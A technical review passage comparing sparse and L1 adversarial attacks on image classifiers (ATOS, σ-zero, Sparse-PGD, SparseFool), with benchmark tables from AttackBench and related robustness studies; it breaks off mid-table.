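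When σ = 0.1, three changes of 0.1 in three different pixels each add 0.39 to the penalty, for a total of 1.18. If the same changes are in the three channels of one pixel, the total is 0.78. As σ approaches zero, the totals approach 3 and 1, the numbers of changed pixels.

For pixels, ATOS starts σ at √3 (about 1.73), which makes the penalty convex over the whole range of allowed changes, and halves σ after every 200 iterations. By the tenth and last stage, σ is about 0.0034, less than one brightness level. For a single colour value, the penalty's pull is strongest when the change equals σ, so it acts on large changes at first and on smaller and smaller ones later. Features that the model needs can stay large once σ is well below them.

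The penalty still has no slope at zero, so ATOS produces exact zeros by rounding the final image to the 256 brightness levels, which removes every change smaller than half a level. If the rounded image no longer fools the model, the attack increases the weight on the loss, usually doubling it, and starts again from the original image.

Heshmati and colleagues prove that the optimisation converges to a stationary point under certain conditions, but this does not guarantee that it finds the fewest possible pixels to change. At the start, the penalty is convex but the network's loss is not.

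Their tests show how much the choice of group matters within a single method. The figures are for untargeted attacks that succeeded on every image.

| Model | Grouped by value: pixels | Grouped by value: features | Grouped by pixel: pixels | Grouped by pixel: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 10 | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152 | 131 | 141 | 98 | 256 |
| ImageNet vision transformer | 283 | 371 | 211 | 605 |

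On each model, counting pixels gave fewer changed pixels and more changed features.

Overlapping windows make the changes cluster. On CIFAR-10, the windows are 4 × 4 pixels and shift by one pixel, so a pixel away from the edge belongs to 16 of them. A second changed pixel far away adds another 16 windows, while one right beside the first adds only 4. The penalty is therefore smaller for a compact cluster than for scattered pixels. On the CIFAR-10 network, the attack changed 15 pixels with overlapping windows, compared with 6 when each pixel was its own group.

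The evidence that ATOS minimises the number of changed pixels is mixed. Heshmati and colleagues did not test it against σ-zero. ATOS changed fewer pixels than PGD₀ in five of six tests, but more in the untargeted test on the vision transformer (211 against 170). They chose the step size and penalty weights by a grid search, with the penalty weight ranging from 0.2 on the vision transformer to 1 on the CIFAR-10 network. An attacker with a new model would probably have to repeat that search, and the running times don't include its queries.

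## Does a small L1 norm mean few changed pixels?

The elastic-net attack and SparseFool minimise the L1 norm because they can't minimise the number of changed pixels directly. Zhong and Liu argue for working with the count directly, but they agree that, among convex budgets defined by a norm, an L1 budget comes closest to an L0 budget. Specifically, if no value can change by more than 1, the L1 norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the number of changed features.

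### The case from sparse recovery

The L1 norm's reputation for giving sparse solutions comes largely from signal processing. A common problem there is to reconstruct a signal z from fewer measurements than it has entries, knowing that most entries are zero. The measurements form a set of linear equations, Az = b, with many solutions. Finding the solution with the fewest non-zero entries is hard in general. But under known conditions on A, that solution also has the smallest L1 norm, so linear programming can find it efficiently.

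One such condition concerns the vectors h for which Ah = 0, since adding such a vector to a solution gives another solution. Minimising L1 recovers every signal with at most k non-zero entries if, in every non-zero h, any k entries have a smaller total absolute value than the rest. Random measurements usually satisfy this condition if there are enough of them.

The only equation in an attack on a linear classifier requires the weighted changes to add up to −m. A single equation never satisfies the condition, even for k = 1. With weights 3 and 2, for example, h = (2, −3) leaves the margin unchanged, and its second entry is larger in magnitude than its first. Changing either value alone could cancel the margin, so there is no unique sparse solution to recover.

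For a linear classifier without a box constraint, minimizing the L1 norm can still give a perturbation that changes only one feature, because a linear program with one equation always has an optimal solution with at most one non-zero entry. Limiting the range of each pixel value removes this guarantee of sparsity. There is then an optimal solution with at most one pixel strictly between its original value and its limit, but any number of other pixels may be at their limits.

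### A linear classifier with a box

Suppose an attacker has to lower a linear margin by 3 and can change three features, with weights 5, 4 and 4.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | L1 norm | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 4 | 4 | | |
| Room to change | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Smallest L1 norm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.725 | 3 |
| Fewest features | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |

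To minimise L1, the attacker changes the feature with the largest weight first, as SparseFool does. Feature 1 reaches its limit after lowering the margin by only 0.5, so the attacker has to change features 2 and 3 as well. To minimise the number of changed features, the attacker should rank them by the most each can lower the margin, which is its weight times its room. Features 2 and 3 can each lower the margin by 2, compared with 0.5 for feature 1, so changing those two is enough.

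The gap can be much larger than one feature. Suppose the margin is 1, one feature has a weight of 1 and room to change by 1, and 100 nearly white features have weights of 1.01 and room to rise by 0.01. The perturbation with the smallest L1 norm, about 0.99, changes all 100 nearly white features. Changing only the other feature would also be enough, and the L1 norm would be just 1% larger.

How much this matters depends on the image. In a purely black and white image, every value can move by either 1 or 0 in the useful direction, so both rankings put the usable features in the same order. Values in colour photographs vary more. With an L1 budget of 12, the steepest step of Croce and Hein changes about 25 values of a random CIFAR-10-sized image. If the gradient were almost equally large everywhere, an attacker who chose the values with the most room to move could use up the same budget by changing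 about 13.

A weighted version of L1 would fix the linear case. If the attacker divides each change by the room available and adds the results, the minimum for the three-feature example is 1.5, reached by changing features 2 and 3 by 0.5 and 0.25. For any linear margin, this weighted sum leads to the same ranking as the count, and rounding up its minimum gives the smallest number of features. A convex substitute is therefore still possible under the box constraint, but the ordinary L1 norm is the wrong one. SparseFool and the elastic-net attack both use the ordinary norm.

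### Dense perturbations on trained networks

On CIFAR-10, an L1 budget of 12 is enough to change 12 colour values from minimum to maximum, or to change almost all 3,072 values by one brightness level out of 256. Whether an attack finds a sparse or a spread-out perturbation depends partly on the model and partly on how the attack updates the image.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied why training against L1 attacks often collapses. The usual training attacks move only the values with the largest gradients, which strongly favours sparse perturbations. A model can learn to resist these but remain vulnerable to denser perturbations with the same L1 budget. This supports Croce and Hein's suspicion about why their SLIDE-trained model failed. Zhong and Liu cite the same work as showing that L1-AutoAttack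 finds non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses.

Jiang and colleagues take a single step along the whole gradient and then project the result onto the L1 ball. They train with a budget of 2ε and set the step's L2 length to √ε, which is about 3.5 on CIFAR-10, where ε = 12. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, the projection would leave roughly a quarter of the values changed, compared with 1% for a single SLIDE step.

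A model trained this way classified 50.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 31.8% to 48.4% for six other fast training methods. Training with AutoPGD reached 55.8% but took 2.58 hours instead of 0.67. The result depends on the training budget as well as the denser step, because reducing the budget from 2ε to ε lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 38.2%.

These experiments show that dense perturbations with a small L1 norm can fool networks. But the models had learned to resist sparse perturbations, so the smallest L1 perturbation that fools an ordinary model may not be dense.

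Fast adversarial training against L0 attacks fails for another reason. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, trace the failure to one-step attacks choosing poor locations for their changes. They also find that existing fast training methods for L1 and other convex norms don't properly solve the problem, so a good one-step L1 attack is evidently not a good one-step L0 attack.

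### Limiting the change to each value

Shirian and colleagues tested whether L1 attacks on ordinary models need large changes to individual colour values. They kept the L1 budget and added a cap c on the change to any single value. The projection is the same as in L1-APGD, except that each value can change by at most the smaller of c and its distance from the edge of the box.

They added the cap to L1-APGD, SLIDE and the L1 version of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), and ran each attack for 100 steps. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. Two models per dataset gave 18 combinations of attack and model. For each, they tried six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and chose the smallest that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's successes.

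They measured how widely an attack spreads its changes using effective support, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂². This is the same lower bound on the number of changed features that gave the rough counts for the elastic-net attack. Ten equal changes have an effective support of 10, and the figure is lower if one of them is much larger than the others.

The table gives the selected cap in brightness levels, followed by the factor by which median effective support grew.

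| Model | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16, 2.5× | 32, 1.5× | 16, 2.9× |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8, 3.7× | 32, 1.3× | 16, 2.4× |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8, 4.2× | 32, 1.3× | 8, 4.4× |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2, 11.3× | 8, 1.6× | 2, 8.8× |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4, 8.4× | 8, 2.0× | 8, 3.4× |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4, 7.5× | 8, 1.6× | 16, 2.7× |

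Shirian and colleagues chose each cap to keep at least 95% of an attack's successes, and a cap of 32 levels or less was enough in every case. The median attack kept 97% of its successes, while its largest change fell by 80% and its effective support almost tripled. The 97% partly reflects how the caps were chosen, so their size is more informative. With a cap of 4/255, an attack has to change at least 1,275 values to use an L1 budget of 20, whereas without a cap it could change as few as 20.

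SLIDE's perturbations spread the least, probably because each step changes only 1% of the values. Its results may also make the cap look slightly better than it is, because the capped runs used the exact projection, while the uncapped runs used SLIDE's own projection, which can leave part of the budget unused.

The uncapped L1-APGD run on the vision transformer was unusually weak, so 95% of its success rate was easy to reach. With the selected cap of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 67.25% of the images, which is only 85% of the rate it reached with a cap of 32/255. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a stronger search made little difference. L1-APGD kept 95.8% of its successes under the selected cap with five restarts instead of one, and FMN kept 96.3% with 500 steps instead of 100.

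### Equal L1 norms, different sparsity

A cap could also increase effective support by changing how much of the budget an attack uses. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues ran the uncapped attack on each image where the capped attack had succeeded, with a budget equal to the L1 norm of the capped perturbation. The uncapped attacks succeeded on 97% to 99.8% of these images. The table gives medians for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

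| | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1-APGD | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.126 | 0.285 | 55 | 38 |
| ImageNet, L1-APGD | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.031 | 0.154 | 981 | 502 |

The clearest evidence that the L1 norm does not determine sparsity comes from running L1-APGD on ImageNet. The attack usually found two perturbations of the same image that had the same L1 norm and fooled the same model, but one had about eight times the effective support of the other.

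Effective support does not count the changed values, and Shirian and colleagues did not report that number. Their other measurements suggest that the cap increases it too, at least on CIFAR-10. In the median uncapped L1-APGD perturbation, the 154 largest changes, 5% of the image's 3,072 values, made up the whole L1 norm to four decimal places. With the cap, the 154 largest made up 98.7%, so the typical capped perturbation changed more than 154 values, though it was still fairly sparse.

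The cap has to be in place during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran the uncapped attacks on CIFAR-10 and then clipped every change to 16/255, L1-APGD succeeded on 46.7% of the images and FMN on 3.8%. Optimising under the same cap raised these rates by 45 and 88 percentage points. Clipping removes part of a perturbation without making up for it elsewhere. FMN probably suffers more because it looks for the smallest successful perturbation, which fails if even a little is removed. The attacks could therefore succeed without large changes, although the perturbations they found without the cap depended on them.

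### Adversarially trained models

The results were more mixed on adversarially trained models. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, L1-APGD met the 95% criterion with a cap of 32/255, and its effective support grew by 53%. SLIDE needed a cap of 64/255, and its effective support grew by 4%. On a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, both attacks needed a cap of 64/255, and their effective support grew by less than 5%.

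L1-APGD did not meet the criterion under any of the six caps on two vision transformers trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. This makes sense because L∞ training helps a model resist small changes to many values, so large changes to a few values are a more promising attack. On such a model, a successful perturbation with a small L1 norm is more likely to be concentrated in a few values.

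SLIDE seems to contradict this on the ImageNet transformer, where it met the criterion with a cap of just 4/255, but the images on which it succeeded were probably easy ones. Even without a cap, it fooled that model on only 6% of the images, compared with 21% for L1-APGD. Success rates were also low, at 8% to 13%, on the two CIFAR-10 models trained against L1 attacks, so those results also cover only the most vulnerable images.

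### Norms between L1 and L2

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested whether perturbations become steadily sparser as the exponent p of an Lp norm falls from 2 to 1, as they should if L1 were the best substitute for sparsity. They used nine network architectures and four datasets. For each model, dataset and p, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original level, so that all the attacks were about equally successful.

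They used L1-APGD for p = 1 and AFW, an adaptive Frank–Wolfe attack, for larger p. AFW doesn't work at p = 1, so they also ran it at p = 1.01. Without the box constraint, the best Frank–Wolfe point changes each value in proportion to its gradient's size raised to the power 1/(p − 1). A value with half the largest gradient changes half as much as the value with the largest when p = 2, a tenth as much when p = 1.3, and about 10⁻³⁰ as much when p = 1.01.

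Such tiny changes have no practical effect, but each one counts as a changed feature. Duhme and colleagues therefore also measured sparsity with the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. Both are higher when a few changes dominate. For an image of a given size, the Hoyer measure and effective support always rank perturbations the same way. A made-up image with 100 values shows how these measures can disagree with the count:

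| Perturbation | Features changed | Gini index | Hoyer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten changes of 0.5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| One change of 0.5 and 99 of 0.0001 | 100 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The second perturbation is sparser by both measures, although it changes every value.

Something similar may have happened when Duhme and colleagues compared L1-APGD with AFW at p = 1.01. L1-APGD changed more pixels on most models, yet they write that it was the sparser attack by the Gini index and the Hoyer measure. Elsewhere they describe its perturbations as noticeably less sparse by those measures too. The ranking depends on the measure if the first statement is right, whereas the second would mean that AFW is sparser by all three measures. Rounding may account for part of AFW's lower pixel count, because adding a change as small as 10⁻¹⁰ to a mid-grey value has no effect in 32-bit arithmetic.

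Averaged over all models, the Gini index and the Hoyer measure both peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the switch between attack algorithms. They also rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so the height of the peak doesn't show how large the difference was. It is too early to conclude that an L1.3 attack is generally sparser than an L1 attack. But the attacks with p near 1 changed a large share of the pixels on the transformers and almost the whole image on adversarially trained models, so a small L1 norm doesn't seem to guarantee few changed pixels.

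### What L1 results imply about the count

L1 robustness is worth measuring for its own sake. An L1 attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones, and L1-AutoAttack's results showed that training against L∞ attacks offers little protection against L1 attacks. Successful dense and sparse perturbations within the budget count equally in this measurement, so a good evaluation should search for both.

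L1 robustness also gives some protection against sparse attacks. Changing k features by at most 1 each gives an L1 norm of at most k. If no perturbation with an L1 norm of 12 or less can fool a model on a given image, then changing 12 colour values, or four whole pixels, can't fool it either. But this requires a proof that no such perturbation exists, because an attack can fail even when one does.

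The protection does not extend far beyond that. Changing 20 pixels can produce an L1 norm of up to 60, so a model trained against L1 attacks can still be vulnerable. Sparse-PGD reduced one such model to 17.9% accuracy with 20 pixels.

Like any successful attack, a successful L1 attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest number of pixels that must change, and this bound may be loose even if the attack finds the smallest possible L1 norm. In the three-feature example, the minimum L1 norm of 0.725 implies that at least one feature must change, and the perturbation shows that changing three is enough, but the smallest number is two. On a network the bound is usually looser still, because the attack may not find the smallest L1 norm and does not favor the sparser of two perturbations with the same norm.

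## Number of changes, success rate and cost compared

Researchers who propose a sparse attack usually test it with their own choice of models, budgets and iteration limits, so results from separate papers can rarely be compared directly. Larger comparisons run many attacks under the same limits and measure how often each succeeds, how many features it changes and how much computation it uses.

### Counting the failures

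The success rate at k describes an attack at a single budget, while the median perturbation size summarizes a whole run, but only if it accounts for failures. Cinà and colleagues treat a failure as an infinitely large perturbation, so an attack that fails on more than half the images has an infinite median.

Averaging the number of changed features over only the successful attacks can rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose attack A changes 4, 6, 10, 20 and 60 features on five images, while attack B changes 5, 7 and 12 on the first three and fails on the last two. A does better on every image, yet its mean is 20 and B's is 8, because B's mean leaves out the two hardest images. If each failure counts as an infinite number of changes, the median is 10 for A and 12 for B.

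This effect can be large, as with the Brendel–Bethge attack. Without a misclassified image to start from, the attack succeeded on 14.7% of the images for a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks. The model already misclassified 10.3% of the images, so about 70% of the successes needed no change. The median number of changes over all the attack's successes would be 0, which looks better than σ-zero's 11, although σ-zero succeeded on every image.

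The published medians include images that the model already misclassifies, counted as zero changes. As a result, all five attacks tested have a median of 0 on two ImageNet models. Their success rates with at most 24 features changed still differ, ranging on one of these models from 56.6% for the elastic-net attack to 85.1% for σ-zero.

Cost is harder to reduce to one number. Query counts don't depend on the hardware, but they weight forward and backward passes equally and leave out computation outside the model. On the same L∞-trained model, the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack used 780 queries per image and the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) used 2,000, yet both took 0.59 seconds. Running time includes all computation but depends on the graphics card and the code. Memory use also matters because it limits how many images an attack can process at once.

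### Minimum-norm attacks with 1,000 iterations

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with seven other minimum-norm attacks, counting each colour value as a separate feature. They used the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images. The table covers the CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks, an undefended CIFAR-10 model and an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18. The Brendel–Bethge results are for the version that starts from a misclassified image.

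| Attack | L∞-trained: median | L∞-trained: success at 24 | L∞-trained: success at any size | L∞-trained: seconds | Undefended: median | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 76.5% | 100% | 0.73 | 5 | 5 | 1.18 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 16 | 66.0% | 100% | 4.68 | 7 | 7 | 231.67 |
| Voting Folded Gaussian | 24 | 51.1% | 99.9% | 0.59 | 11 | 14 | 1.22 |
| FMN | 26 | 48.9% | 100% | 0.59 | 7 | 12 | 0.73 |
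| Primal-dual | 63 | 26.8% | 100% | 0.64 | 27 | not run | not run |
| Elastic net | 90 | 16.3% | 100% | 1.92 | 126 | 460 | 4.13 |
| SparseFool | 3,072 | 18.7% | 56.4% | 11.31 | 3,072 | not run | not run |

σ-zero had the lowest median on all three models, and among the attacks that take about a second or less, it is well ahead on the robust one. Brendel–Bethge comes closest. On two models trained against L1 attacks, it needed a median of 34 and 22 features, compared with 32 and 20 for σ-zero, so σ-zero's main advantage there is speed. Cinà and colleagues describe σ-zero as 10 times faster than Brendel–Bethge on one of these models and 100 times faster on an ImageNet model. The times in their own table give factors of 7 and 74, though on the ResNet-18 above the factor is almost 200.

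With 100 iterations instead of 1,000, σ-zero no longer had a clear lead in sparsity. Brendel–Bethge had the lower median on five of the ten CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero had it on four, and they tied on one. On one model trained against L2 attacks, Brendel–Bethge succeeded by changing at most 24 features on 63.6% of the images, compared with 56.9% for σ-zero. Brendel–Bethge starts from a misclassified image, which probably helps most when there are few iterations to find the boundary. It was still slower on that model, at 0.40 seconds per image compared with 0.11 for σ-zero, and it took about 20 seconds per image on ImageNet.

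Every attack ran with its default settings, which is consistent but doesn't show each attack's best performance. For instance, Matyasko and Chau had given their primal-dual attack about 50 times more iterations than the default. The elastic-net attack is at a disadvantage because it minimises the L1 norm and its default penalty is weak.

### Why SparseFool did so badly

SparseFool's median of 3,072 means it changed every colour value in the image, which is strange for a sparse attack. Modas and colleagues reported medians of 11 to 13 pixels on undefended CIFAR-10 networks. Cinà and colleagues used mostly robust models, counted features instead of pixels and kept the default settings, but none of these differences explains the gap.

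Adversarial training does make SparseFool's task harder, but the median of 3,072 also appears on the undefended model in the table.

Each pixel has at most three features, so changing 13 pixels would change no more than 39 features. SparseFool should then have succeeded on most images by changing 50 features or fewer. On the undefended model, it did so on 11.2% of images, including the 5.2% that the model already misclassified.

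SparseFool's default λ of 3 makes it aim past the boundary. This can't explain the CIFAR-10 results either, because Modas and colleagues used the same value there, but it may have worsened the results on MNIST, where they used 1. SparseFool changed a median of 469 of the 784 pixels on one MNIST model and 463 on the other.

Zhong and Liu ran the official SparseFool code, also with λ = 3, and got results much closer to the original ones. The attack fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on 59.4% of the images by changing up to 10 pixels, and on 82.5% by changing up to 20. This suggests that the other tests had a problem, either in the code or in how it handled particular networks.

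The pattern of successes supports this. On the undefended model, SparseFool's success rate was the same at 24 features as at 50, so it found either a very small perturbation or a huge one. It did better on a model trained against L1 attacks, where its median was 69 and its success rate was 91%. One possible cause is that the plane lay outside the box of valid pixel values. The published algorithm would then push every value to the edge of its range without reaching the plane. Whatever the cause, these figures are weak evidence of how sparse SparseFool's perturbations are when it works properly.

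### Fixed budgets

To compare σ-zero with attacks that take a budget, Cinà and colleagues stopped σ-zero as soon as it found a perturbation within the budget. They ran PGD₀ and both versions of Sparse-PGD (masked and unmasked gradients) separately for each budget, for 1,000 iterations each. The table shows the success rate on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24 features.

| Model | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, masked | Sparse-PGD, unmasked | σ-zero |
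|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.6% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 38.2% | 66.4% | 66.3% | 77.1% |
| Trained against L2 attacks (Augustin and colleagues) | 32.4% | 58.9% | 64.8% | 75.1% |
| Trained against L2 attacks (Engstrom and colleagues) | 37.9% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| Trained against L1 attacks (Croce and Hein) | 23.0% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| Trained against L1 attacks (Jiang and colleagues) | 34.4% | 50.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |

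Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that Sparse-PGD wins on the last model in the table, where it leads by 0.2 percentage points with 24 features and 1.9 points with 50. They don't mention that, with 24 features, one of its versions also beats σ-zero on the undefended model and on the second L2-trained model. These leads are small, whereas σ-zero leads by about 10 points on two models in the table and by 16 on another L∞-trained model.

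Extra iterations made little difference. With 5,000 iterations on the L∞-trained model in the table, σ-zero succeeded on 80.9% of the images and the better version of Sparse-PGD on 71.9%. On ImageNet with 100 features and 1,000 iterations, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of the images for the ResNet-18 and Sparse-PGD on 95.4%. For a robust vision transformer, the rates were 78.8% for σ-zero and 66.3% for Sparse-PGD. PGD₀ was too slow to include.

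Sparse-PGD needed far less computation than σ-zero on the undefended network, the easiest model to attack. With a budget of 24 features, its masked version used an average of about 20 queries per image, compared with about 220 for σ-zero. This is probably because Sparse-PGD stays within the budget from the start, while σ-zero may first find a larger perturbation and then have to shrink it. On the L∞-trained model, the two were close, with about 740 queries for masked Sparse-PGD and 650 for σ-zero.

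### Features and pixels on the same model

Zhong and Liu count pixels and don't test σ-zero, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Cinà and colleagues. But both groups seem to have tested the same L1-trained network. Both took a model from Jiang and colleagues, and in both papers it misclassifies 23.8% of the images before any attack. The table combines the two sets of success rates on this network.

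| Attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 24 features | 50 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 30.3% | 35.1% | 39.2% | 31.8% | 43.1% | not given |
| SAIF | 36.8% | 43.1% | 50.0% | not run | not run | not run |
| PGD₀ | 43.3% | 53.3% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 45.0% | 68.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, masked | 55.3% | 70.4% | 81.9% | 50.4% | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, unmasked | 55.0% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 55.9% | 84.6% | 99.6% |
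| σ-zero | not run | not run | not run | 55.7% | 82.7% | 99.1% |

Each pixel has three features, its colour values, so 10 pixels contain 30 features and 20 pixels contain 60. On this network, the best attacks did about as well with 24 freely chosen features as with 10 whole pixels, and slightly better with 50 features than with 20 pixels. Choosing colour values individually therefore reduces the number of changes, but by much less than a factor of three. The ratio could differ on other networks.

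PGD₀'s success rate depends heavily on the settings. Zhong and Liu gave it up to 15,000 iterations per image, and it succeeded on 53.3% of the images with a limit of 15 pixels. Cinà and colleagues gave it 1,000 iterations, and it succeeded on 45.0% with a limit of 50 features. Fifteen pixels are only 45 features, so any attack that succeeds within 15 pixels also succeeds within 50 features, and the 45.0% figure clearly understates what PGD₀ can do.

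The gap between the two versions of Sparse-PGD also differs between the two papers. They are almost equal in Zhong and Liu's pixel-based comparison, but the unmasked version is 8.7 points ahead with 50 features. With 5,000 iterations, that lead fell to about 5 points. Perhaps exploring untouched values helps more when there are three times as many positions. A test that runs only one version may underestimate Sparse-PGD.

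### How AttackBench scores attacks

*AttackBench* tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks across four norms, with at most 2,000 queries per image. It wraps the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, which stops further progress without crashing the attack. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, because some implementations return only the last one.

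The score is called optimality, and it uses the curve of a model's accuracy against the perturbation budget. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any of its attacks found, and these form the best-known curve. The optimality of an attack on one model is

(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy before any attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best-known curve. The score is 100% for an attack that matches the best-known result on every image and 0% for one that never succeeds within ε₀.

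Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the best-known attacks on them change 2, 4 and 12 features. Another attack changes 3 and 6 features on the first two images and fails on the third. The area under each curve is the average perturbation size, counting a failure as ε₀ = 12. The area is A = 7 for this attack and A* = 6 for the best-known attacks, so the attack scores (12 − 7)/(12 − 6) = 5/6, or 83%.

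This avoids choosing one budget, but it makes the score sensitive to the hardest image. If the best-known attack on the third image needed 100 features instead of 12, ε₀ would rise to 100 and the same attack would score 98%, even though it did no better on the first two images and still failed on the third. The ranking of attacks on one model is more informative than the gaps between their scores, and scores on different models aren't directly comparable.

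The benchmark measures the smallest successful perturbation for each image, so fixed-budget attacks need an extra step. It runs each of these attacks at ten budgets, starting at 100 features for L0, and doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has both an upper and a lower limit, it narrows the range by binary search. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 100 iterations. This considerably handicaps PGD₀, which does much better with restarts.

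### The L0 and L1 rankings

These are the L0 scores on the five CIFAR-10 models, using the better of the two FMN implementations.

| Model | σ-zero | FMN | Voting Folded Gaussian | PGD₀ | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.2% | 87.5% | 66.9% | 51.0% | 28.4% |
| Certified defence | 99.3% | 84.5% | 94.3% | 86.9% | 58.5% |
| Trained to generalise to unseen attacks | 99.2% | 83.4% | 74.2% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
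| Obscured gradients | 96.7% | 92.8% | 87.5% | 91.0% | 50.9% |
| Trained on attacked and augmented data | 99.8% | 78.4% | 78.2% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Average | 98.4% | 85.3% | 80.2% | 66.7% | 39.3% |

σ-zero comes first on every model, and it also leads on ImageNet with an average of 99.8%. The order below it is less stable. The Voting Folded Gaussian Attack is second on the model with a certified defence, and on ImageNet it succeeded on only 63.6% of the images. PGD₀ and the primal-dual attack swap places there.

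These scores don't show that σ-zero is close to the true minimum, because the best-known curve comes from the attacks in the benchmark. The benchmark included only six L0 implementations, and neither Brendel–Bethge nor Sparse-PGD, which came closest to σ-zero in the tests by Cinà and colleagues, was among them. Adding either could improve the best-known curve and so lower σ-zero's score. On the network from Jiang and colleagues, unmasked Sparse-PGD would probably rank first.

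For L1, the lead is much narrower. The primal-dual attack came first on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%, followed by L1-APGD with 90.9%. On ImageNet, L1-APGD scored 98.0% and the primal-dual attack 97.3%, but L1-APGD took about three times as long. *AttackBench* attributes L1-APGD's running time to its original code and the search over budgets. The elastic-net attack scored 70% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on ImageNet.

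The primal-dual attack is the best L1 attack on CIFAR-10 and the worst L0 attack in the same benchmark. It uses a different penalty for each norm, and a thousand iterations seem to be enough for L1 but not for L0. A method's success under an L1 budget is evidently a poor guide to how few features it can change.

Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use only its direction, so the step size doesn't depend on the gradient's size. None of the attacks that rank first uses a fixed step size.

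### Who ran the comparisons

The two highest-scoring L0 attacks, σ-zero and FMN, both share authors with *AttackBench*. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio worked on σ-zero and the benchmark, and Pintor, Biggio and Roli worked on FMN and the benchmark. Two more of the benchmark's authors, Rony and Ben Ayed, wrote AdvLib, one of the libraries whose implementations score best. The choice of competitors and default settings matters a great deal, and researchers know their own attacks best. This overlap doesn't invalidate the results, and the benchmark's code is public. The two leading L1 attacks come from other groups.

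Zhong and Liu belong to a different group, though they were also testing their own attack. Their results support Sparse-PGD's advantage over PGD₀, SAIF and SparseFool. Cinà and colleagues found the same order for the attacks that both studies tested.

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 offer partial outside checks, but none repeats the feature-count comparison between σ-zero and Sparse-PGD. Shirian and colleagues tested only L1 attacks, and Heshmati and colleagues left out σ-zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests both σ-zero and Sparse-PGD, but it counts pixels rather than features and proposes a competing method.

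### One attack, several implementations

An attack's implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, the original L1-APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. *AttackBench* traced the gap to the default number of random starts, which is one in the original code and five in the toolbox. The extra starts use up the queries at the first few budgets, so the attack stops before trying smaller budgets. Five starts would be an advantage in a test without a query limit.

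The elastic-net attack scored 70% in the Foolbox library and 53.3% in the toolbox, where it succeeded on only 85.2% of the images. The toolbox version used 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes, while the Foolbox version used 923 of each. The two FMN implementations differed by less than 3 points on every CIFAR-10 model under L0.

Changing the loss function can have an even larger effect. In the ImageNet tests with the L2 norm, the original code for APGD, which L1-APGD builds on, scored 36.2% with the cross-entropy loss. AdvLib's version, which uses a ratio of logit differences by default, scored 95.9%.

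Some implementations didn't run reliably. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashes during the projection. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if it can't find a misclassified starting point for every image in a batch. Foolbox's version continues when this happens, but in the L1 tests it succeeded on only 38% of the images and averaged 623 forward passes and 36 backward passes, so it presumably spent most of its queries searching for starting points.

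## Do gradients find the right pixels?

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, but a sparse attack changes a few pixels by most of their range. The pixels with the largest gradients at the original image may therefore be the wrong ones to change.

Suppose an image has a margin of 1 and two black pixels, A and B. Raising A by t lowers the margin by 2t − 2t², and raising B by t lowers it by 2t² − 0.2t.

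| Increase t | Reduction from A | Reduction from B |
|---|---|---|
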